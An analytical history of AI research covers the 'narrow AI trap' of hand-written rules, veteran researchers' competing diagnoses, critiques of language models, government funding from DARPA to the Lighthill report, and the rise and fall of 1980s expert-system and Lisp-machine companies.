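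If a vision group designs its program to output a list of labelled objects, and a planning group designs its program to take such a list as input, both can publish improvements for twenty years without anybody checking whether seeing produces a list of labelled objects. If it doesn't, both groups have been improving the wrong component. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, added that the design of ordinary computers had pushed researchers toward models of thought quite unlike biological intelligence.

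### The narrow AI trap

Voss and Jovanović think that a project can end up with narrow AI even if it has a good theory, a good team, enough money and the right benchmarks. They call this the "narrow AI trap". People want to show the most progress in the shortest time, and the quickest way is usually to build the programmer's own intelligence into the program.

In a hypothetical project, five people want to build a program that can learn any office job as a new clerk does, by watching and asking questions. An investor will pay for it if the program can take bookings for a veterinary surgery within a year.

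1. In the first month the program learns from recorded calls and handles 40 of 100 test calls correctly.
2. Many of the failures involve callers who say "a week on Tuesday". The team could improve the learning method until the program works out such phrases for itself, which might take six months and might not succeed. Or a programmer could spend an afternoon on a rule that finds the next Tuesday and adds seven days. The programmer writes the rule, and the score rises to 46.
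3. Other callers ask for "jabs" or "boosters". The programmer types in a list of vaccines and their nicknames, and the score reaches 52.
4. By the end of the year the program has 900 such rules and handles 93 calls. The investor is delighted, and a second surgery signs up.
5. A dentist asks for the same service. The veterinary rules are useless there, and the program falls back to about 40, because nobody has touched the learning method since the first month.

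Each of these decisions was reasonable. A correct booking raised the score equally whether the program or the programmer had worked out the answer, so the score could rise for a year without the team getting any closer to a program that learns.

Voss's own company did much the same thing. Voss writes in *The Secret is Out* that around 2019 it had a general prototype that gave impressive demonstrations. The company then turned to call centres, and its staff added many hand-written rules about language, logic and business to make the product competent quickly, "stepping into the Narrow AI Trap (with eyes wide open)". The commercial version has brought in more than $100 million. In late 2024 the company went back to general AI and began by removing the rules.

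Voss had understood the danger long before. When Faggella interviewed him for *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, the company was called Adaptive AI and made software for answering phone calls. Voss said that hard-coding human knowledge was "always quicker and cheaper", and he was already using the phone business to fund a separate research company. People who understand the trap can still be caught in it, because they have salaries to pay.

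The trap does harm only if the alternative would have worked. If the team could have improved the learning method in six months, writing the rule in an afternoon saved time only in the short run. If no method available in 1985 could have learned those phrases, even in six years, the programmer lost nothing by writing the rule, and the customer got a booking system. Voss's account explains why people stopped working on general learning, but not whether they would have succeeded had they continued, which depends on methods, computers and data.

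### Each veteran blamed the neglect of his own approach

| Who | What the field neglected | What he worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat | Common-sense knowledge | A hand-built store of common-sense knowledge |
| Minsky | Theories of how to combine many methods | Two books proposing such a theory |
| Schank | Large stores of real experience, well indexed | Programs that reason and teach from past cases |
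| Brooks | Complete creatures acting in the real world | Mobile robots |
| Voss and Jovanović | Systems that learn by themselves in real time | Voss's company sells one |

This pattern doesn't imply that the researchers were dishonest, because people tend to work on whatever they think others are wrongly ignoring. But it means we can't tell from their testimony which neglected approach would have succeeded, especially since the proposed remedies conflict.

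Lenat's remedy for missing common sense was to have people enter it by hand, but Voss sees entering knowledge by hand as the problem. In *AI?*, Schank (2008) doubted that experts could even state what they know, since most human reasoning is unconscious and people make up the explanation afterwards. He had noticed that experts get faster as they learn more, while expert systems got slower as they gained rules.

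Researchers also disagreed sharply about robots. Brooks wanted mobile robots to be the foundation of AI research. Minsky, in 2011, objected to "rather dumb robots that have beautiful facial expressions" and to the vast amounts of time students spent on them. Etzioni replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could study complete agents more cheaply inside real software, such as an operating system or a database.

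Schank held that real AI meant a machine that learns, and that by this standard nobody had yet done any AI. Minsky thought no single learning method would ever be enough. In *I want an anti-fad fad*, he asked for more people to work on theories that combine other theories, which was his own subject.

Schank and Minsky agreed that intelligence depends on finding the right old story among a huge number. They were friends, and Schank called Minsky the smartest person he had ever known, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between strangers.

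These accounts are also one-sided, because researchers whose methods were winning had little reason to write essays about what had gone wrong. Hayes, a science writer, gives more of their side. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s learned from its games and pursued goals and subgoals. Chinook, which became champion in 1994, had no hierarchy of goals and relied on deep search and a table of more than 443 billion endgame positions. Translation programs that analysed grammar and meaning lost ground to programs that counted which words appeared together in bilingual documents. Hayes sympathized with Minsky, who had complained in the 1990s about "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", but found the complaint hard to defend when the shallow methods kept winning.

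Some of the veterans' technical judgements have aged badly. Minsky told Discover that a neural network can't do logical reasoning, and that the popular methods were making little progress because they were fairly simple. In 1974 Schank decided that a Yale colleague was not doing AI, because the colleague's program recognised the spoken numbers one to ten by comparing each sound with a stored pattern. It would have needed hundreds of thousands of patterns to cover all of English. By 1991 Schank admitted that a program with that many patterns had become conceivable, so his sense of what would "scale up" had depended on the computers of 1974.

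### Voss's verdict on language models

In 2023 Voss and Jovanović wrote that large language models were "extremely unlikely" to grow into AGI with relatively minor enhancements. They said the models were unreliable and unpredictable, and couldn't reason robustly, monitor their own thinking or learn in real time.

The claim about reasoning has held up worst. General-purpose models have since produced major mathematical proofs. According to The Hornet, a business newsletter, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. Voss could fairly reply that developers have made substantial additions to the models of 2023, such as heavy training on problems with checkable answers. But they made these additions to the kind of model he had ruled out.

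On reliability, Voss calculates in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* that a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get eight steps in a row right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model never notices a mistake. If the model catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and eight steps succeed 96% of the time. Models that write software can run their code and see it fail, which is one reason they can now finish tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Voss's calculation still applies to work where nothing signals an error.

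His point about learning has held up much better. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explained in October 2026 that developers still freeze a model's weights, the learned connection strengths, before release, so nothing the model reads or hears afterward changes them. The model can keep notes and reread them, but Voss argues that these never become part of what it knows, and that it may fail to find or use them properly.

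Retraining the model on each new experience risks catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights for a new task damages performance on old ones. There are signs of progress. Mint describes a 2025 experiment in which MIT researchers had language models write their own training notes and update their weights from them. A small model that had solved none of the puzzles in a test set then solved over 70%. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), says forgetting is "totally curable", but he also thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually, so he too is recommending what he works on.

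Voss's own alternative remains far behind. Around the start of 2026 he reported that his twelve-person team had trained its system to roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old. He estimated that with about fifty more people, the system could reach adult level in 18 to 24 months.

Language models also complicate the idea of the narrow AI trap. In an interview with Earley, Voss put GPT-3 beside Deep Blue as a system whose intelligence belonged to its designers. Yet nobody at OpenAI wrote rules about vaccines or dental appointments, and one language model can take bookings for both the vet and the dentist. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan on how odd this was. Earlier landmark systems each had a particular purpose, and so did language models, but their training produced something general. Predicting the next word is as narrow a goal as any benchmark. Language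 models avoided the trap because their developers improved the score by improving the learning, with more data and computing power, and mostly left the knowledge to be learned from the data.

François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of general reasoning, has more recently made almost the same complaint about fashion as Minsky. His complaint is about language models, the method that has since advanced fastest. He said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI "by five to 10 years" by drawing money into language models (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

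### Did the incentives cause the delay?

The people quoted here disagreed about nearly every technical question, but most said that they had too little time, that too few jobs supported long projects, and that small results were rewarded. Their agreement is good evidence that researchers felt these pressures, but much weaker evidence that the pressures caused the delay.

After 2012, academics still had to publish, and researchers still chased benchmarks and followed fashions. Voss and Jovanović were complaining about all of this in 2023, during the fastest progress the field had ever had. Incentives that stayed the same can't by themselves explain why progress sped up. Benchmarks even helped, since neural networks won over computer-vision researchers in 2012 by beating every rival in an annual image-recognition contest. The incentives could still have mattered in combination with other obstacles.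 A student in 1985 who ignored them and worked on neural networks would have had slow computers and little data to train them on, and would probably have achieved little.

Lenat's case is hard to explain by impatience. By the time he asked at Stanford what had happened to AI, he had already spent more than twenty years on a single long-shot project.

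## Government funding and its ups and downs

Marvin Minsky complained that government agencies had shifted from funding people to funding only plans. American budget records mostly support his complaint, but they give much less support to the broader claim that a shortage of money held AI back.

Early funding was small. The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Minsky and John McCarthy started their AI project at MIT in 1957 on a verbal agreement that gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". Funding grew much larger after the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing office in 1962. One large MIT project could soon spend about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The historian Thomas Haigh writes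 in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA reportedly outspent all the world's other funders of AI combined. MIT and Stanford got the largest share, without formally competing for it or promising specific results.

### From laboratories to projects

In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own budget line, which he had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. The same year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to projects with a "direct and apparent" military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) found that the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

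George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, asked six questions about every proposal, including what would count as success and what the milestones were. AI researchers told him that his job was to get the money to good people and not ask questions. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". At the start of the 1970s, DARPA's computing office spent about 60% of its budget on basic research and 40% on applied research. Under Heilmeier, those shares roughly reversed and the office's total budget stopped growing.

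The leading AI laboratories' losses are harder to establish. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that DARPA staff had wanted to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year "to almost nothing" (Garvey, 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*). The National Research Council concluded that the flow of money to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "even diminish much", although DARPA demanded more reports and more tangible results. Both accounts could be true if the cuts varied by research subject. DARPA did move money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, the builder of the robot Shakey.

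### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the attack was directly on the goal of general intelligence. The Science Research Council, which funded most university research, was receiving more and more grant applications for AI research, and the largest group, at Edinburgh, wanted an expensive American computer. The Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent about two months on the survey, and charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day (Agar, *What is science for?*, 2020). The Council published it in 1973 with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

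Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. He thought both had clear purposes and had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. Category B was the "bridge" between them, mainly the building of robots that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. He found its progress even more disappointing and saw no good reason to fund it. Without category B, AI would no longer be a single subject, and the search for general principles of intelligence would not belong to any field.

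Lighthill also argued that combinatorial explosion limited how much faster computers could help programs that search for a solution. A program that considers ten options at every step and looks ahead *n* steps has to examine 10ⁿ sequences, so a computer 1,000 times faster lets it look only three steps further. In theorem-proving, he wrote, this effect rapidly cancelled out the gains from better machines. He praised Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that obeyed commands about a table of blocks, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer".

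The survey was less independent than it looked. Agar shows that the Council gave Lighthill initial direction, and Haigh writes that it wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, thought that most AI researchers would not recognise their work in the survey's three categories. A rejoinder in *Comments on Martin Lam's article* defended choosing an eminent outsider as normal British practice.

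An overview added decades later to the online copy of Lighthill's report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Lighthill denied doing any harm. In 1982 he wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". But a few weeks earlier Roger Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, had co-written a review that called for a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which casts doubt on Lighthill's claim that AI was flourishing there.

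### Was there a "first AI winter"?

Histories of AI usually place a first AI winter between about 1974 and 1980, citing the Lighthill report, the changes at DARPA and the recollections of people like Moravec. Haigh objects that this evidence concerns a handful of famous laboratories, whose members went on to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs. He also thinks it unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory had much effect abroad, although the National Research Council says it prompted the Pentagon to set up its own review of AI.

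Haigh found two sets of figures on the whole field. The first is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The second is Google's count of words in English books, in which the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its use had stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age.

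These figures show that interest in AI was growing, but people could join a society without having a grant. Some of the new members were probably students, since American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. Others worked in neighbouring fields and thought AI might be relevant to them.

Haigh is probably right that the field as a whole had no AI winter in the 1970s. But the people who most wanted general intelligence worked disproportionately in the few laboratories where funding tightened, and they lost freedom even as the field grew.

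Nobody disputes that an AI winter began in the late 1980s. On the same Google count, mentions of AI had fallen by 2010 to less than a third of their peak, but the count misses work that continued under other names. In 1984, at a conference panel on "the dark ages of AI", the Yale researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which companies and governments gave up on AI and everybody quickly renamed their projects. Many researchers did rename them. Communications of the ACM notes, for instance, that work on neural networks continued under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

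### The big programmes of the 1980s

Between the funding squeeze and the later collapse, AI had its most generously funded decade yet. Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and pioneer of expert systems, praised it in Tokyo and then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. Garvey argues that he exaggerated the threat, because the project concentrated on basic research and included no plans for commercial products. His warning was still effective, and other governments funded programmes of their own.

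| Programme | Money and dates | Stated goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $500 million over ten years, announced in 1981 | New kinds of computer, and AI software for the Japan of the 1990s | A stronger research base, but no lead over the United States |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | $1 billion, 1983–1993 | Machines that see, hear, speak and think like a person, with three military uses | Useful speech, language and planning software, and fast parallel computers, but no machine intelligence |
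| Alvey (Britain) | £350 million, about $500 million, from 1983 | Stronger British computing, with one part on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" | New money for AI laboratories, but no second phase |

American computer scientists later called the Japanese project a failure, but Garvey points out that they didn't judge the Western programmes by the same standard. One person at a Strategic Computing conference considered that programme already a success because "we've got the money".

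Strategic Computing is the best-documented program because DARPA commissioned Alex Roland and Philip Shiman to write its history, although the agency withdrew its support before they finished. Even they had to file a freedom-of-information request to learn what the program cost.

Under the plan, better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run better AI software, and the software would be used in a self-driving army vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, conceived the programme as a broad investment in technology and thought nobody could predict where research would lead. But Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, needed definite products to persuade Congress to fund the programme.

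The part closest to general intelligence was what Roland and Shiman call a "generic expert system", a shell good enough at reasoning that a customer could add the rules of almost any field. In 1984 DARPA gave IntelliCorp, a small Californian company, a contract for about $1.3 million to build one, and hired a second company for a similar job. IntelliCorp's program was supposed to make plans, compare hypothetical situations, improvise shortcuts and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities separately, but nobody combined them all in one shell. Saul Amarel, who later ran the office, considered a generic expert system a contradiction in terms.

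DARPA stopped work on the army vehicle at the end of 1987. By then Congress and the White House had cut the budget sharply. The figures only partly support some insiders' claim that these cuts caused the programme's failures. Between January and July 1986 the offices that ran most of the programme lost 31% of their combined budget, but funding for the AI part of Strategic Computing fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and it rose to $22.9 million the next year. Research on new computers was cut far more, so some AI projects never received the parallel machines they expected.

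### How much went toward general intelligence

The National Research Council published figures for all US federal spending on AI research in the middle of the boom. The table below rearranges them to show Strategic Computing on its own line.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 81.5 | 86.0 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 54.5 | 73.0 |
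| Strategic Computing | 49.0 | 116.0 | 115.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 252.0 | 274.0 |

Spending rose more than two and a half times in four years, and even spending on basic research almost doubled. One observer inside DARPA worried that the manager of AI research might not find enough scientists to spend the money on.

The $116 million for 1986 overstates what AI received, because it covers all of Strategic Computing, including chips and parallel computers. The programme's AI branch, which covered expert systems, vision, speech and language, had $19.8 million that year, or about a sixth. The military applications also used AI, but they were specific products. DARPA's AI managers had made expert systems their main focus, and about 60% of the programme's money went to industry. None of the government budgets had a line for general intelligence. The most openly general project of the decade, Lenat's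 Cyc, began in an industrial consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan.

During the slump, funders spent less and still preferred applied work. DARPA's budget for basic research in information sciences, which covered AI and other fields, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. In 1995 the agency had about $60 million for an applied programme in intelligent systems and software.

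### Did progress follow the money?

The veterans wanted long-term funding with few conditions, and the three leading American laboratories had something close to it for most of the 1960s. The laboratories produced the Lisp language and early programs for planning, vision and language, but nothing that worked far outside a simplified test world. The funding may not have lasted long enough, but this difficulty appeared before funding tightened.

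Funding was far greater in the 1980s, and progress depended heavily on the task. The Strategic Computing programme funded several kinds of AI at once, under the same managers and through the same budget cuts. Speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, while expert systems and vision, which had looked the most promising, were the greatest disappointments. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme advanced where the technology allowed. Extra funding for hand-written rules brought poor returns because it paid for more rules, and each new field needed its own.

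The 2012 breakthrough came after two decades of slump. Funding then rose sharply, and it sped up progress because researchers now had a method that improved when they bought more computing power.

Budget records have limits as evidence. Roberts admitted that his office wrote its AI submissions to Congress to emphasise possible uses and not theory, so some of the shift from basic to applied research in the 1970s may have been only a change of label. Money also moved between Strategic Computing and secret programmes. A former DARPA budget official guessed that the amounts moved in each direction were about equal, but the historians could not check this.

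The records also cannot show what researchers would have done with steadier funding. Much of it would probably have gone to methods the leading researchers already favored, rather than to neural networks, which eventually worked. The most widely used AI textbook of the late 1970s, by the director of MIT's AI laboratory, did not mention neural networks, and its main rival, published in 1983, dismissed them in two sentences. The slump may even have helped, since AI became more varied once researchers lost faith in the dominant approaches, according to the summary of a later column by Haigh, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM.

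Speech recognition comes closest to a test of the effect of government funding, because DARPA stopped paying for it and later resumed. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's best program came closest and may have met the target, but DARPA had not settled in advance exactly how it would test the programs. Some of its managers judged the effort a failure, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase. It did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

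James and Janet Baker, who had used statistics to recognise speech as students at Carnegie Mellon, took the approach to IBM in 1975. Their program handled a 1,000-word vocabulary, but a large IBM computer needed about an hour to decode one sentence. The Bakers later founded a company, which won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. They did not see until late 1993 that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous speech, and their product went on sale in 1997. Steady public money from 1976 might have improved the method sooner, but customers would still have had to wait for faster computers.

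## The expert-system and Lisp-machine companies of the 1980s and what became of them

DARPA's contract with IntelliCorp for a general-purpose expert system was a small part of a large business. In 1986 forecasters expected the market for AI products to reach between $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990, but it reached about $400 million.

The main study of what went wrong is an MIT master's thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999). Phillips traced thirteen companies through news archives and press releases, interviewed more than twenty people who had worked in or around them, and drew heavily on Harvey Newquist's 1994 book *The Brain Makers*. She chose these firms because the press had praised them highly and many had then failed.

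That choice suits a study of how companies get into trouble, but it makes causes hard to establish. Most of her firms had academic founders, for instance, but that says little about why they struggled unless successful software companies had fewer of them. She also describes four firms that were more promising, but she picked them because they were doing well in 1999. Her supervisor, Patrick Winston, had co-founded one of the four and advised one of the thirteen.

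Phillips's written sources are a useful check on memory. Mark Fox co-founded Carnegie Group, an expert-system firm with roots at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Business Reviews of Initial Companies*, a 2018 discussion at the Computer History Museum, he recalled that the firm became profitable soon after he replaced its chief executive in the mid-1980s, and that it later sold for about $15 million. Phillips cites a Harvard case study in which Carnegie had not made a profit by 1989, and the buyer's press release, which gives the price as $35 million.

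### Teknowledge, a seller of shells

Edward Feigenbaum, Douglas Lenat and 18 others, many of them Stanford researchers, founded Teknowledge in 1981. The company began by selling courses on expert systems, which lasted from one day to six months. In 1984 it released M.1, a $12,000 shell for personal computers, at a fifth of the price of IntelliCorp's shell, KEE. Salespeople straight out of business school demonstrated M.1 to large corporations with a program called the Wine Advisor, which chose a wine to go with a meal, but the corporations were not impressed. Teknowledge also made a more powerful shell, S.1, for workstations, but customers who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite all their rules to use it.

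General Motors bought 11% of Teknowledge for $3 million in 1984, and Procter & Gamble and others followed. Teknowledge went public in March 1986 at 81 times its annualised earnings. Denny Brown, an early employee, remembered revenue of about $25 million a year in the mid-1980s, with custom applications bringing in the most. This is consistent with Phillips's figures, which show that services made up half of Teknowledge's sales in the second half of 1985 and software a quarter.

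Some of the custom work was very good. Brown described a program for General Motors' finance arm that looked for fraud or mismanagement in car dealers' accounts, a task only two people at the client knew how to do. Shortly before the program was ready, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the client $8 million. The team ran the unfinished program on the dealer's old books, and it found the problem in records from about a year before the collapse. But Brown added that building such systems took Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI.

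By 1988 a rival was selling an expert-system shell for $99. Teknowledge lost $10 million that year on revenue of $14 million, laid off staff and merged with American Cimflex, a manufacturing-software firm that was also in financial trouble. The merged company returned to the Teknowledge name in 1993 and was profitable by the end of 1994, with DARPA contracts as its main business. Brown dates the company's bankruptcy to December 2013, while Senator thinks it stopped operating between 2007 and 2010.

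IntelliCorp started in 1980 by renting out genetics software, and it raised $9 million on the stock market in 1983. Its best year was 1989, when it made a profit of almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million. It then shifted its focus from KEE to a newer product, and confused customers stopped buying. A deal to sell the company for $34 million fell through in 1991.

### Symbolics, a maker of Lisp machines

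In the mid-1970s researchers at MIT's AI laboratory built a computer specifically for Lisp, because ordinary machines ran large Lisp programs badly. By 1980 other laboratories wanted one, and two companies set out to supply them. Richard Greenblatt, one of the designers, co-founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and wanted to fund its growth from its own profits. Symbolics raised venture capital from the start and hired fourteen of the laboratory's programmers. Its head, Russell Noftsker, had been the laboratory's administrator.

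The Lisp machines had windows, a mouse and a linked online manual, all remarkable in 1980. Symbolics had 300 employees by the start of 1984 and went public that November. In 1986 it held 58% of a $200 million market.

Symbolics' managers made serious mistakes. In 1984 they began selling the next model before it was ready, so customers stopped ordering the current one. Noftsker then shipped new machines that did not work, to book the sales, and had engineers fix them afterwards. In 1986 the company signed ten-year leases on offices it soon did not need.

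Even with better managers, the Lisp-machine companies would have faced a serious hardware problem. If a Lisp machine runs Lisp three times as fast as an ordinary workstation, and ordinary workstations double in speed every 18 months, the workstation catches up in 18 × log₂3 months, or about two and a half years. To stay ahead, a Lisp-machine maker had to improve its design just as quickly, but Symbolics could spread the cost of designing its main model over only one or two thousand machines, while makers of general-purpose chips had far more customers.

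The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Tom Knight, another of the designers, told Phillips that the machine was still much more productive than a Sun workstation but cost about twice as much. By 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. By 1999 its software could run on an ordinary Digital Equipment computer that imitated the old chips, about as fast as it had run on the chips themselves.

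LMI failed sooner. By the end of 1983 it had sold only 23 machines, all built by hand. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of the company, then licensed its design and competed with it. LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987. In 1986, some of its employees had left to start Gensym, which sold expert systems for controlling industrial processes. Gensym went public in 1996 and had more than 250 employees when Phillips wrote.

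### Applied Expert Systems, a seller of finished applications

A company could also supply the knowledge for an expert-system shell when its customers could not. Fred Luconi and Randall Davis, who had helped found Teknowledge, tried this in 1983 with Applied Expert Systems, or Apex. Their program, PlanPower, did the work of a personal financial planner, recommending investments based on a client's assets, income, goals and tolerance for risk. It was working after eighteen months. Travelers Insurance paid for its development and installed it in its own offices.

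PlanPower ran only on a Xerox Lisp workstation, however, and Apex agreed in 1985 to buy 1,000 of them for $20 million. Most financial planners did not yet use computers, and some feared that this one would take their jobs. Then changes to American tax law destroyed the tax shelters that Travelers had been selling, and Travelers pulled out. Apex's annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million "in a day". The new law would also have made many of the program's rules wrong.

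Palladian, another application company, raised more than $20 million in venture capital with a business plan that its founder, Philip Cooper, had written as his master's thesis at MIT. Its first program, priced at $95,000, advised companies on large investments and drew on the expertise of MIT professors. Its second program cost $136,000, but Palladian sold the rights to Carnegie Group for $30,000 within the year. Carnegie moved the program to the personal computer and charged $4,000 for it. Palladian closed in May 1989. Cooper blamed its dependence on Lisp, while Phillips suspects that the professors' knowledge was too academic for working managers.

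### Where the firms stood in 1999

| Firm | Main product in the 1980s | Position in 1999, according to Phillips |
|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Shells and custom systems | Independent, selling software for sharing knowledge |
| IntelliCorp | Shell | Independent, selling business-process software |
| Inference | Shell and custom systems | Independent, selling online customer-service software |
| Carnegie Group | Custom systems and shell | Part of Logica, a British firm |
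| AICorp | Database queries in English, later a shell | Part of Platinum Technology |
| Neuron Data | Shell for personal computers | Independent, selling customer-management software |
| Gold Hill | Lisp for personal computers | Independent, still selling Lisp tools |
| Lucid | Lisp for general workstations | Broken up; another firm sold its Lisp |
| Apex | Financial planning | Independent, selling network-management software |
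| Palladian | Advice for managers | Bankrupt |
| Symbolics | Lisp machines | Bankrupt; a successor supported its software |
| LMI | Lisp machines | Bankrupt |
| Cycorp | None; Lenat founded it in 1995 to continue Cyc | Independent, selling services built on Cyc |

Four of the thirteen companies (31%) failed outright, including Lucid, whose creditors got about twenty cents on the dollar. Phillips reports that venture capitalists expect about 30% of their companies to fail and another 50% to survive but do poorly, with profits coming from the rest. The failure rate was therefore ordinary, at least in this small, hand-picked sample, but it was unusual that no company became a great success and that most of the survivors had moved to a different business.

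### Why customers stopped buying

Customers who bought a shell had to get the rules out of their own experts, and few could. IntelliCorp ran apprenticeships to teach them how, but most of the successful systems that used KEE were still built by its own engineers or by customers they helped closely. In *Why Did Expert Systems Decline?*, another discussion at the 2018 museum meeting, Lenat recalled that customers of Inference's shell usually began by turning off its advanced features because they did not understand them. Feigenbaum summed up the problem as "We were selling reasoning, not answers." In 1987, the head of Fujitsu's laboratories had asked him to tell Americans that it was "too hard to get the knowledge".

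The companies therefore had to do their customers' work for them. Investors had wanted products that could sell in large numbers, but they often got consulting companies, which need roughly twice the staff to earn twice the revenue. Custom applications still made up 70% of Carnegie Group's revenue around 1990, down from 90% in 1986. Inference's consulting unit earned all the company's profit from 1988 to 1990. Venture capitalists pressed such firms for more products, even though the existing ones didn't work without consulting.

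Connecting an expert system to a company's other software was also difficult. A program that approves credit needs each customer's payment history, which a bank already keeps in a database. Unless somebody connects the two, a clerk has to retype the history, and the copy soon goes out of date. Most early expert systems were written in Lisp, so connecting them required Lisp programmers, who were scarce and expensive. Feigenbaum once tried to get IntelliCorp's software onto the main computers of the oil company Shell, but the manager in charge thought he was crazy to suggest putting Lisp on them.

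Phillips also blames inexperienced managers from academia, and plenty of anecdotes support him. IntelliCorp, for example, went through five chief executives. But at the museum meeting Paul Harmon, who wrote an industry newsletter, pointed out that the firms selling shells for personal computers and mainframes were not academic, and their market faded at about the same time. Brad Allen of Inference added that people with similar academic backgrounds had done very well in networking and databases.

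Allen had a better explanation for the misjudgement. Inference was making a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping its shell, because government money had created many customers who wanted to try the technology. The company took them for the first buyers in a much larger market. After experimenting, they decided that the software was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. NASA, for instance, could not use a shell that needed a Lisp machine, so it wrote its own version and licensed it cheaply to industry.

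Harmon argued that few companies had ever needed large expert systems, since demand for them had not appeared in the following thirty years. Lenat replied that nobody else at the table would agree. Most of the others there had founded or worked for these companies, so their disagreement is not very strong evidence against Harmon.

### What it cost to keep XCON up to date

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed the most famous expert system, XCON (originally called R1), for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how it read a customer's order, worked out which parts to add or replace, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980. According to Communications of the ACM, the first version had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved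 more than $40 million a year.

DEC kept changing its products, so it had to keep changing XCON's rules. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, 1987). That is about twelve changes every working day. Feigenbaum put the cost of upkeep at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, which is about $870 for each changed rule.

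Each change also became harder as XCON grew, because the number of pairs of rules that might conflict rose from about 115,000 to about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but anyone editing a rule has to know which ones do. Soloway and colleagues found that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) called maintenance the system's most serious drawback.

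XCON was still worthwhile for DEC, whose claimed savings were about fifteen times Feigenbaum's figure for upkeep. But the savings grew with the number of orders, while the cost of upkeep depended on how complicated the products were and how often they changed. A manufacturer with an equally complicated catalogue but a fifteenth of DEC's sales would have roughly broken even. This helps explain why the best-known successes were at very large companies. American Express, for example, earned a return of 45–67% a year on a program from Inference that helped staff decide whether to approve card purchases. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could have afforded.

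### Where the technology went

Rules survived as a feature of other software. Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies added them to their products. Feigenbaum remembered some Oracle employees who attended his all-day tutorial in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break they had told him that they could put the whole idea into their own system and did not need his companies.

Several of the old shell vendors later sold "business rules" software to banks and government agencies. Harmon explained that this was easier because the customers' rules were already in manuals, so nobody had to interview an expert to learn them. He had heard that Wells Fargo at one point had a team of 300 people working on such rules.

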